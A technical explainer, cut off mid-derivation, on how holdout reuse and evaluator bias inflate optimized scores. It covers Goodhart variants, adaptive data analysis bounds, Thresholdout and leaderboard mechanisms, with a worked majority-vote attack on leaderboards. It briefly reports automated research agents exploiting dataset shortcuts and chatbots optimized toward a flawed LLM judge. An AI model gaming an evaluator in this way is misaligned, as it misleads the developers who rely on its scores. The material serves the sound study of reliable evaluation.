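# Holdout validity and evaluator bias when a score is optimized

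## The two errors in an optimized score

Holdout validity concerns whether a score on a limited set of test cases would hold up on fresh cases of the same kind. Evaluator bias concerns whether the scoring rule measures what people want. Both matter wherever developers improve a system by scoring several versions, keeping the best and trying again, as in most of machine learning and some other work, such as testing trading strategies on past prices. Either problem can inflate the winning version's score, and developers cannot tell from the score alone which one is responsible.

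Developers choose between candidates, which may be trained models, prompts, programs, or single answers to a question. A test case is one input, such as a customer's question to a chatbot. The evaluator, or metric, is the fixed rule that turns a candidate's behaviour on a case into a number. It is sometimes an exact check, such as whether a program returns the right output, but often it is a reward model (a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer) or a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade. The holdout is a finite sample of test cases that developers keep apart from training and use to score candidates. A candidate's reported score is the average of the evaluator's marks over the holdout.

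The developers then search for the candidate with the best score. In the simplest version, they score a batch of candidates once and keep the best. More often the search is adaptive, meaning that later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones. Software now runs this loop with little human help. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, compares ten such systems. In one of them, AIRA₂, eight LLM workers each take an earlier solution to a machine-learning task, modify it and submit the result. A separate program scores the submission on held-out data that the workers never read, and the scores decide which solutions later workers build on. A search done by hand can also be adaptive. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out that a user who submits a trading strategy, reads its score and picks the next variant on the same data has already made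 the search adaptive and lost the ordinary guarantees of a held-out test.

### Splitting the error

Two quantities stand behind a reported score, and developers can normally only estimate them. One is the population score, M: the average score the evaluator would give the candidate over the whole distribution of cases, if somebody could run them all. The other is the intended objective, G: the quality the designers want, which the evaluator stands in for. Write R for the reported score. Then for any candidate

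R − G = (R − M) + (M − G)

This holds because M cancels, and it is useful because the two brackets have different causes. R − M is the sampling error, which exists because the holdout is a finite sample. M − G is the evaluator bias, which would remain even if the holdout contained every possible case. "Bias" here means a signed number for a particular candidate. It is negative when, for example, a grader marks down good answers for their unusual format.

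Suppose an LLM judge passes 86% of a support chatbot's answers to 500 held-out questions, so R is 0.86. The same judge would pass 83% of answers over all the questions customers might ask, so M is 0.83. Careful human graders who check each answer against the company's real policies would pass only 70%. If we accept their verdicts as the best available measure of quality, known as gold labels, G is 0.70. The score is therefore 0.16 too high, of which 0.03 is sampling error (R − M) and 0.13 is evaluator bias (M − G). Perhaps the judge passes polite, confident answers that are wrong about refunds.

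More questions would reduce the sampling error but not the 0.13, because they only make the estimate of M more precise, and M is the wrong quantity to estimate. If the judge marks each answer pass or fail and the true pass rate is 0.83, the standard error of the score is about 0.017 with 500 questions and about 0.0017 with 50,000. With 50,000 questions, a sampling error of 0.03 would be next to impossible for a chatbot that the developers had fixed in advance.

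The sampling error in the example is nearly two standard errors, which would be unusual for a single chatbot but is ordinary for the best-scoring of many. Suppose the developers had tried twenty versions, each with an M of exactly 0.83, and the versions' sampling errors on the 500 questions were independent. The highest of the twenty scores would then be about 0.86 on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that, on a fresh selection set, the measured gain of the best-scoring of K candidates exceeds its true gain by (1 − h²)σκ on average, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With twenty identical chatbots, h² is zero and κ is about 1.87, which gives the 0.03 difference above. Real versions of one chatbot tend to get the same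 questions right, which makes the inflation smaller. An adaptive search can make it larger, because each round of scores carries some information about the 500 questions and later candidates can fit them. Sampling error that grows in this way is called adaptive overfitting.

Writers do not always distinguish the two errors. Akhbari calls the whole distance between an evaluator's score and true quality the "proxy-quality gap", and likens optimizing the evaluator to minimizing training loss, with true quality as the held-out test set. The analogy suits sampling error but not evaluator bias, because a held-out test applies the same metric to new cases, while true quality differs from the evaluator's score even on the same cases. In one of Akhbari's examples, automated research agents found shortcuts in their datasets, such as giving the most frequent answer to mathematics problems, that also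 worked on the held-out split. A score that carries over to new cases can therefore still be a bad guide to quality.

### When bias affects the choice

A large evaluator bias does not necessarily harm selection. If the judge overrates every version of the chatbot by 0.13, the best version still scores highest, so the developers would choose the right version to ship even though they would overestimate how good it is.

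Suppose a second version gives shorter and plainer answers. Human graders would pass 0.74 of them, but the judge favors longer answers and passes 0.80. The bias is 0.13 for the first version and 0.06 for the second. Developers who choose by M pick the first version, even though its human pass rate is 0.04 lower. If the bias were 0.13 for both versions, the second would score 0.87 and win. Exploitable evaluator bias is bias that differs between the candidates a search can reach, so that selecting on the score also selects for the bias. The term applies even when, as here, no one set out to exploit anything.

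Garai and Samui (2026), in *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, formalize the two errors in a search for neural networks small enough to run on microcontrollers. Training every candidate in full would take too much compute, so they train each one briefly on about 3% of the data, guided by a larger "teacher" network, and score it on a small separate set. The score equals the accuracy the network would reach with full training, plus a bias from the shortened training, plus sampling noise. Scoring on more examples reduces only the noise. The bias also probably varies between networks, because a short training run may make small networks look weaker than they are and large ones stronger.

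Their proof splits the bias into a part common to all candidates and a part specific to each. Subtracting one score from another cancels the common part exactly. The remainder depends on Δ, the true difference in accuracy between two networks, and on ξ, an upper limit on the size of the candidate-specific bias. Their bound on the chance that the scores put the pair in the wrong order falls exponentially with n(Δ − 2ξ)², where n is the number of evaluation cases. When Δ is smaller than 2ξ, they replace the term in brackets with zero. The bound is then useless, and the scores may put the two networks in the wrong order however many cases the developers use.

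In Garai and Samui's experiment with the ordinary teacher, Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.74 on one audio task and 0.62 on another. When a selectively mismatched teacher increased the candidate-specific bias, τ fell to 0.41. The proof covers a fixed set of candidates. It does not guarantee anything about a whole search, where a wrong choice in one round changes which candidates exist in the next. For whole searches, Garai and Samui report only experiments, in which their method ran 2.2 times faster than a search that trained every candidate in full.

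LLM judges have biases of both sorts. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, list position bias (a preference for an answer because of where it appears in a comparison), verbosity bias, severity and self-enhancement, and argue that no amount of additional data can remove them. Severity is fairly harmless when one judge grades every model, since a harsh judge is harsh to all of them. Verbosity bias and self-enhancement depend on which model wrote the answer, so they can reorder a ranking. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five models served as judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first under its own judgment, while the panel as a whole ranked it last. On a second benchmark, four of the five judges produced the same order, so how much the choice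 of judge matters varies with the task. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work by Dorner and colleagues showing that judge bias can disturb rankings even when the judge is highly accurate.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people steer by it is usually named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography places the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" in a paper on British monetary policy, published in the volume of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that, as an adviser at the Bank of England, he had helped to estimate what looked like a stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down. Critics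 blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which led banks to compete for deposits. He noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart based what he calls a "jocular footnote" on this: a pattern that economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* credits it to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

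As Goodhart's law spread, it came to cover several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four, and reviews of LLM evaluation such as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) still use this scheme.

- Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect proxy contains some error, so that choosing the highest values of the proxy also chooses large errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team that drafts on height alone and gets players who are good, but not as good as their height had suggested.
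- Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches values so unusual that the relationship people saw among ordinary cases no longer holds. Height helps at basketball over the normal range, yet the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the proxy and the goal fails to follow, because the correlation between them did not depend on that action. Sales of wedding rings may predict births a year or so later, but, as Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains, a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would find couples marrying and having children without them.
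- Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents, who have aims of their own and behave in ways that break the link between the metric and the goal. The usual story, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection among existing options. Causal failure requires an intervention that changes the system, and adversarial failure requires a second party. Several can occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that an agent gaming a metric may do so by making a regressional or extremal problem worse. The second party need not be a person, since Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space is bound to include some candidates that amount to adversarial strategies. They also suggest that the failures tend to appear in order as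 optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is roughly right, good results under a weak search are only limited evidence that a metric will work under a strong one.

The taxonomy does not correspond exactly to the two errors. Manheim and Garrabrant also write M for the metric and G for the goal, but their M is the number the decision-maker acts on. They have no separate symbols for a score on 500 questions and a score on all possible questions. In their simplest model of the regressional case, M equals G plus normally distributed noise, which could be luck in the draw of questions or a lasting quirk of the judge that favours some chatbots.

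Theorems from the field of adaptive data analysis bound the difference between R and M, even when a search has reused the same holdout many times. A developer who has such a bound, and whose score has risen over a long search, still needs to know which of the four Goodhart failures the bound rules out.

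## What is proved about reusing a holdout

A holdout can mislead badly even if nobody sees its cases, as a simple attack shows. Suppose a coin toss decides the yes-or-no label of each of the n cases. Nothing predicts a coin toss, so every candidate has a population score M of 0.5. A competitor submits k candidates that guess at random, reads their scores, and swaps the yeses and noes of each one that scored below 0.5. The competitor's last candidate gives each case the answer that most of the k guessers give after these swaps. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version that discards the low scorers, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) includes code for the version that reverses them.

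The last candidate's apparent accuracy takes a few lines to derive. A random guesser's score has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). Its average distance from one half, in either direction, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times that standard deviation, or 0.4/√n. After the reversals every guesser sits on the good side of one half, so a typical guesser agrees with a given holdout label with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. Count a vote as +1 when it agrees with the label and −1 when it does not. Each vote then averages 0.8/√n, and the k votes add up to 0.8k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right whenever the sum is positive. By the normal approximation this has probability

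Φ(0.8·√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

For n = 1,000 and k = 100 this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. On fresh cases the same vote is right half the time, so the sampling error is 0.10, more than six times the standard error of a single score. Smith and Ullman (2025), in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, also put the overestimate at about 0.10 for these values, using a variant that weights each guesser by its distance from one half. If the competitor had kept only the best of the 100 guessers, the score would have been about 54%. The gap grows with k, and with 1,000 guessers the vote would score about 79% and the best single guesser only 55%.

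The competitor needs no information about the cases. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the competitor submits 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 count toward the score, and the vote becomes biased on those 4,000 although the competitor never learns which they are. A similar bias can arise without bad intentions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who checks whether each of d attributes leans positive or negative in the data and then combines them all into one linear model. If the data are pure noise, the model's true correlation is zero, but its apparent correlation averages √(2/π)·√(d/n). The constant and the square root are the same as in the attack, although the analyst is doing something close to ordinary feature selection.

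### Counting what a search could have learned

The simplest cure is to restrict the feedback and then count the ways the search could have gone. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a candidate that developers chose before they drew the holdout. If the evaluator gives each case a mark between 0 and 1, then

Pr(|R − M| > τ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nτ²).

With N such candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2N·exp(−2nτ²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a failure probability β that the developers can accept, and solving for τ, gives

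τ = √( ln(2N/β) / (2n) ).

N appears only inside a logarithm, so it costs little to test many candidates that do not depend on the holdout.

In an adaptive search, the candidates depend on the holdout only through the feedback. A developer can be treated as a fixed rule that turns the feedback so far into the next candidate. Training data and random seeds are part of the rule because they are independent of the holdout. In principle, someone could therefore write out a tree of all possible searches before the holdout is drawn. The first candidate is the root, and each possible reply leads to the candidate the developer would submit next. The holdout determines which path the search takes through the tree, but it cannot add candidates to it. The union bound therefore covers the whole tree, with N equal to the number of possible transcripts (complete records of the replies). Applying the bound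 requires only counting the transcripts, not knowing the developer's rule or writing out the tree.

The majority attack can be used to check how tight this bound is. The competitor uses only one bit from each guesser, whether it scored above or below one half, so 100 guessers allow 2^100 transcripts. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the formula gives τ ≈ 0.19. The attack achieves 0.10, so for feedback of this kind the counting bound is within a factor of about two of the best possible. Rounding the scores would not have stopped the attack. The guarantee depends on the number of possible transcripts relative to n. If the competitor read all 100 scores exactly, each with 1,001 possible values, the formula would give 0.59, which is no constraint.

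Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the count to AI agents that do machine-learning research, and they reduce the feedback almost to nothing. After each submission the agent learns only whether the model beat the running best. The agent may submit 50 models, and the run stops after 7 improvements. To identify the model at the j-th improvement, it is enough to know when the first j improvements happened. The first submission always counts as one, so there are "49 choose j − 1" possibilities. With 5,000 holdout cases and a 5% failure probability spread evenly over the seven improvements, the formula gives these intervals:

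| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Interval around the holdout score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | ±3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | ±3.6 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | ±3.9 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | ±4.2 points |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | ±4.5 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 points |

So allowing for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the interval. If the agent had seen exact scores, the same argument would give about ±21 points. Splitting the 5,000 cases into 50 separate samples of 100, one for each model, would give about ±20. These are worst-case limits, and the real error may be far smaller. Bertran and colleagues tighten the limits by up to a factor of two for classification tasks where accuracy is far from one half.

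Counting also gives a bound at the end of a search. Suppose an agent summarizes its best strategy in a short message, and a fresh agent that has never had feedback from the holdout builds a model from that message. The number of possible messages then limits the new model's sampling error. For a message of 32 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a holdout of 5,000 cases, the interval is about ±20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally plausible. The interval applies only to the rebuilt model and does not directly bound the original model's error.

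Feedback that seems limited can make the counting bound too loose to be useful after a single round. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an LLM repeatedly rewrites the prompts and tools of a coding agent. After each round it receives a short summary of which of 50 validation tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, without the tasks' content. Such a list can take up to 2^50 forms, and with only 50 tasks the counting bound is already ±62 points after one list. Wang and colleagues recognise that validation accuracy may overstate test accuracy, bound the difference by how much the feedback reveals, and measure final performance on separate tasks not used in the search.

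The same counting argument allows more queries if developers guess each answer before they consult the holdout. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a procedure for this called Guess and Check, in which the analyst computes an answer and a tolerance on a separate guess set. If the holdout roughly agrees, the procedure returns the analyst's own answer, which reveals only that the check passed. A failed check reveals more, so the number of transcripts depends mostly on the number of failures. After i − 1 queries with f failures, it is "i − 1 choose f" times the number of combinations of values the failures could have released. An analyst who usually guesses well can therefore make a great many queries.

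### Differential privacy as a form of stability

Counting suits coarse replies, but developers usually want a number after every submission. Dwork and colleagues found a way to provide one by borrowing from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a condition on a randomized algorithm that works on a database of personal records. It requires that changing any single record hardly affect the probability of any output. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible outputs,

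Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here the database is the holdout, and each record is a test case. To meet the condition, the holdout's owner adds random noise to each score before releasing it. One case can shift an average over n cases by at most 1/n, so noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric and sharply peaked) with scale σ gives ε = 1/(nσ).

*Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith and Ullman, 2023), an earlier version of the same lecture, sketches a proof that differential privacy limits overfitting. The proof picks a holdout case at random, draws a fresh case from the population, and compares the original search with a full rerun in which the fresh case replaces the chosen one. By differential privacy, the two runs produce nearly the same distribution of final candidates. In the rerun, the chosen case is outside the holdout, so it is a fresh case for the new candidate. Because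 both cases came from the same population, the new candidate's expected score on the chosen case equals the original candidate's expected score on the fresh case. The final candidate's expected scores on holdout and fresh cases therefore differ by at most about ε + δ.

A plain average is stable in the everyday sense, because one case moves it by only 1/n, but an analyst can magnify that small change. In the majority attack, a guesser with 499 right answers out of 1,000 is reversed and one with 500 is not, so a single label can turn a candidate into its opposite. Adding noise to the score makes each outcome almost as likely with one label as with the other. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) calls this a distributional notion of stability.

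Differential privacy also has two properties that an adaptive search needs and that older notions of stability lack. The first is closure under post-processing, meaning that anything an analyst computes from private outputs is itself private. The next candidate therefore inherits the guarantee, however the analyst chooses it. The second is adaptive composition, meaning that a sequence of private steps is still private, with a larger ε, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. By simple addition, k steps of ε each have a total of kε. A finer theorem makes the total grow roughly as √k·ε but adds a small δ. For example, a hundred answers with ε = 0.001 each have a total ε of 0.1 by addition and about 0.05 by the finer theorem, with δ equal to one in a million.

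Too little noise lets the analyst overfit, while too much makes the scores useless. Smith and Ullman's 2025 lecture puts the expected error after k rounds at roughly √k/(nσ) + σ, where the first term is overfitting and the second is the noise itself. The sum is smallest at σ = k^(1/4)/√n, where the error is about k^(1/4)/√n. With plain scores it can reach √(k/n). Turned round, and without constants and logarithms, these expressions give the number of rounds that a holdout can support at tolerance τ:

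- plain reuse supports about nτ² rounds
- reuse with added noise supports about n²τ⁴ rounds

For n = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, these rates give 25 rounds without noise and 625 with it. The second number is the square of the first, so noise gains nothing when the holdout is so small that nτ² is near 1. The original bound of Dwork and colleagues corresponds to n²τ⁵, which is only about 31 rounds here. The better rate depends on the tighter analysis in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). In practice the gain can be smaller than the rates suggest. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, Smith and Ullman report that noise reduces the overestimate from about 0.10 to about 0.06.

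### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score wastes much of the holdout, because many scores would only confirm what the developers already knew from the training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout, which checks every query against the holdout but reveals a number from it only when the training data are misleading. A query is any function that gives each case a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the candidate's answer passes and 0 if it fails. The holdout's owner sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and the algorithm runs as follows.

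1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T, to get a noisy threshold.
2. When a query arrives, it checks the budget. If nothing remains, it refuses to answer.
3. It computes the average of the query on the training set and on the holdout, and takes the difference between them.
4. It compares the size of the difference with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
5. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The developers could have computed this number themselves, so all they learn is that the two averages roughly agree.
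6. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduces B by one and draws a new noisy threshold.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer lies within τ of the population value until B queries have overfitted the training set. The required holdout size n grows with the logarithm of the total number of queries and, at best, with √B. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n if B grows more slowly than n². The training set only supplies a first guess at each answer, and any other source of guesses would work. The choice of source matters for large neural networks because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. With guesses from the training set, nearly every query about such a network would exceed the threshold and use up the budget.

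The proof's constants are so large that, for τ = 0.05, 100 queries, a budget of one overfitted query and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout cases. Testing each query on a fresh sample would take about 166,000 cases in total, and by the counting argument one-bit replies would need only about 14,600. Thresholdout's guarantee requires fewer cases than fresh samples only when there are thousands of queries. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their own test. In that test an analyst had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 attributes, none related to the labels. The analyst built a classifier from the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in both sets. Its accuracy was over 63% on an ordinary holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout,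 the reported accuracy stayed within the chosen threshold, 0.04, of the true accuracy. When 20 attributes were weakly related to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simulated analyst, and the theorem does not cover the looser settings.

The same paper shows how to combine counting with differential privacy. Both limit what Dwork and colleagues call max-information, which measures in bits how much an output can change the odds of any particular holdout. If a search has extracted b bits, an unlikely overfitting event becomes at most 2^b times as likely, apart from a small extra failure term. Bits from successive steps add up, so developers can mix one-bit replies with noisy scores that satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 in a single search and keep one running total.

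### The Ladder and the Shaky Ladder

Competition organisers face an easier problem, because a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism uses this fact and a step size η fixed by the organiser. If a new submission beats the previous best by more than η, the mechanism releases the submission's score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

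The proof counts transcripts again. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each improvement is at least η, so there are at most about 1/η improvements. The times of the improvements and their rounded values determine the transcript. The logarithm of the number of transcripts is therefore about 1/η, up to logarithmic factors, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about √(1/(ηn)). Rounding adds another η. The two terms are equal when η = n^(−1/3), so the total error is also about n^(−1/3). The number of submissions k enters only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can have an error below about √(log k/n), even if the candidates do not depend on the scores.

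Random guessing, as in the majority attack, reveals little under this mechanism. Each new best score is harder to beat, so after k guesses the competitor has seen only about log k improvements. Hardt's attack gets around this when the holdout contains some easy cases whose labels the competitor already knows. The competitor can deliberately miss them at first and then correct a few more with each submission, so the score keeps rising and the competitor keeps getting feedback on the hard cases. Hardt uses the idea to prove that no leaderboard can improve on n^(−1/3) if the scores it releases stay very close to the raw holdout averages.

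Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds noise to both the comparison and the released score. Each release is a differentially private step with parameter ε, and there can be at most about 1/η releases, where η is the improvement required for a new release. Overfitting then contributes about ε/√η to the error, while the noise means η must be at least about 1/(εn), where n is the holdout size. The error is smallest, at about n^(−0.4), when ε = n^(−0.6) and η = n^(−0.4). For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 0.046 for the Ladder and about 0.025 for the Shaky Ladder, against a floor of 0.01. In simulation, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, less than the theorem requires, neutralised most of the majority attack.

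Hardt conjectured in 2017 that the lowest achievable leaderboard error might be n^(−1/2), but also showed why this would be hard to prove. Anyone with a more accurate leaderboard algorithm could encode arbitrary queries in a series of submissions and infer the answers from when the leaderboard score changed. Any improvement on n^(−0.4) would therefore also improve the best known method for answering general adaptive queries.

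The Ladder's guarantee also assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the holdout size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a team uses ten accounts, the holdout must be ten times as large.

### What no efficient method can do

With noise, the number of rounds a holdout can support grows with n², which is close to the limit for fully general queries. Hardt and Ullman, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), and Steinke and Ullman, in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), together showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² queries from an analyst who chooses them adaptively and knows the true distribution of the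 data. Answering more would take time exponential in the number of attributes that describe a case.

The limit concerns computing time. The founding paper by Dwork and colleagues includes a slow algorithm that can answer a number of queries almost exponential in n. The algorithm has to keep track of every possible case, and 1,000 yes-or-no attributes already allow 2^1000 cases, so it is useless for text or images.

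Thresholdout and the Ladder handle far more than n² submissions without contradicting these results, because Thresholdout stops after B overfitted queries and the Ladder never reveals how a losing submission scored. The hardness results also concern the worst possible analyst, and evidence from competitions, benchmarks and the agent experiments of Bertran and colleagues suggests that ordinary research overfits a holdout much less.

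### The conditions

These guarantees depend on how the developers set up the holdout and the search. Breaking any of the following conditions can void the guarantees without any visible sign in the score.

- The holdout cases must be independent draws from the population that the developers care about. Hoeffding's inequality uses this directly, and so does the swap argument for differential privacy. If 5,000 questions came from 500 customers who each asked nearly the same thing ten times, the holdout would be worth about 500 cases, and the narrowest interval in the table above would widen from ±2.4 to about ±7.5 points. If customers' questions change after the developers collect the holdout, the score describes a population that no longer exists.
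- The developers must fix the metric in advance, and each case's mark must have a known range. Suppose they read the holdout results, decide that the judge is too strict and rewrite its instructions. The new judge then depends on the holdout in a way that nobody counted, and M itself has changed. The budgets, step size and failure probability also have to be set before the search starts.
- Information about the holdout must reach the search only through the mechanism. A developer who reads a few failed cases to see what went wrong has left the tree of transcripts, and so has one who trains on data that include copies of holdout cases. Bertran and colleagues enforced the rule in software by keeping the validation files out of the agent's workspace, instead of relying on instructions to the agent.

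Under these conditions, the proofs hold for any rule for choosing the next candidate, even that of a hostile competitor who knows the mechanism in full and wants the score to be wrong. But they bound the distance between the released score and M, not the intended objective G. Take the support chatbot whose LLM judge passes polite, confident answers that are wrong about refunds. A developer could use all 50 submissions to make the chatbot more polite and more wrong, and the seventh improvement's holdout score would still be within 4.7 points of the share of answers that this judge would pass over all customers' questions. Because the derivation does not involve G, the interval would be just as narrow if careful human graders rejected every answer.

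## Which Goodhart failures the holdout guarantee covers

The failures a holdout guarantee rules out depend on the exact wording of the theorem. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* states the guarantee as a game between the holdout's owner and an adversary. The adversary chooses any distribution of cases, and the owner draws n cases from it and keeps them hidden. In each of k rounds, the adversary submits a query, which may depend on all the earlier answers, and the owner's algorithm returns a number. The algorithm counts as accurate if, for every adversary, all k answers lie within τ of their population values with probability at least 1 − β.

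The developers score a chatbot with a single query in which the chatbot answers the question and the LLM judge marks the answer. The population value of this query is M, and nothing in the game corresponds to G.

The probability in the theorem comes only from the draw of the holdout cases and any noise the owner adds, so the theorem limits an error only if a different draw could have removed it. Each Goodhart variant can be tested by imagining that the developers score the winning candidate again with the same evaluator on fresh cases from the same population. The guarantee covers the failure if the inflated part of the score would disappear, but not if it would come back. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter on training chatbots from human feedback, makes nearly the same distinction between overfitting and over-optimization, in which a model really improves on an imperfect metric.

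Whether the holdout guarantee covers a failure also depends on which number is the proxy and which is the goal. If developers select models by training accuracy and care only about M, then a model that has memorized its training data is a Goodhart failure, and a holdout will detect it. The verdicts below assume that developers select on the holdout score R and care about G.

### Regressional failures

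Suppose the candidates' values of G are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is G plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The scores then have variance 1.25, and G accounts for 80% of it, so a candidate that scores s has an expected G of 0.8s. A winner that scores 2.5 has an expected G of 2.0 and an expected error of 0.5. This holds however many rivals it beat, because their scores provide no information about its G. Having more rivals only makes a winning score of 2.5 or higher more likely.

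This calculation does not depend on where the error came from, but the result of a second test does.

- If the error came from the drawn cases, then M equals G and the winner was lucky in its questions. Its score on fresh cases averages 2.0.
- If the error belongs to the evaluator's response to that candidate, then M is 2.5. The judge likes something about this chatbot, and likes it equally on new questions. Its score on fresh cases is 2.5 again.

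The holdout guarantee covers sampling error but not evaluator bias that differs between candidates. In practice both are present, which makes the result of a second test easy to misread. If case noise has a variance of 0.10 and the evaluator's bias a variance of 0.15, a winner that scored 2.5 has an expected G of 2.0 and an expected M of 2.5 × 1.15/1.25, or 2.3. Developers who retest it on fresh cases would see the score fall from 2.5 to about 2.3 and might conclude that they had found all the inflation, when another 0.3 remained because of evaluator bias.

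Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations (Muehlhauser, 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

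Disappointment persists even when the analyst usually chooses well. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from the 0.22 they originally gave. When the gap is two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.21. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same point about decision trees, where the decisions may be good but a naive estimate of their value will be too high.

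Smith and Winkler's remedy is to state a prior distribution for the true values and apply Bayes' rule to the estimates, as in the step from 2.5 to 2.0 above. This correction needs the variance of the whole error, but a holdout reveals only part of it. The spread of a candidate's marks across cases gives the standard error of its score, which measures case noise but not how much the judge's bias varies between candidates.

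Suppose the developers collect enough cases to reduce the variance of the case noise to 0.0025, while the variance of the bias is still 0.25. A correction based on the standard error would lower the winner's score of 2.5 to 2.494, but the correct value is 1.996. Both figures assume normal errors, and the results can be much worse with heavier tails, as the next section explains.

The way developers phrase a query can also bring back the optimizer's curse. The theorem in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* covers some queries that are not averages, including the highest of several averages. For these, the population value is the expected result on a fresh holdout of the same size. Consider the twenty chatbots that each had an M of 0.83 and whose best score averaged 0.86. If the developers ask for "the best score among these twenty" as a single query, its population value is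 0.86, because the best score would also average 0.86 on fresh holdouts. An answer of 0.86 therefore satisfies the theorem, although no chatbot has an M above 0.83. To avoid this, the developers must first identify the winner and then query that chatbot's score separately.

### What accurate scores say about the choice

A bound on every score also limits how much a wrong choice can cost. Suppose each reported score lies within τ of its M. Let a be the candidate with the highest reported score and b the candidate with the highest M. Then

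M(a) ≥ R(a) − τ ≥ R(b) − τ ≥ M(b) − 2τ.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the two scores, and the middle step holds because a won. The chosen candidate's M is therefore at most 2τ below the best candidate's. With τ = 0.03, the loss is at most 6 points, and it can come close to that. For example, a candidate with an M of 0.80 may score 0.770 while a rival with an M of 0.745 scores 0.775, a loss of 5.5 points. The argument needs accurate scores for the losers as well as the winner, because the best candidate can lose only when its score is too low or a rival's is too high.

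The same steps show what the bound does for G. Write B for the evaluator bias, M − G, and let c be the candidate with the highest G. Since M(c) is no higher than M(b),

G(c) − G(a) ≤ 2τ + B(a) − B(c).

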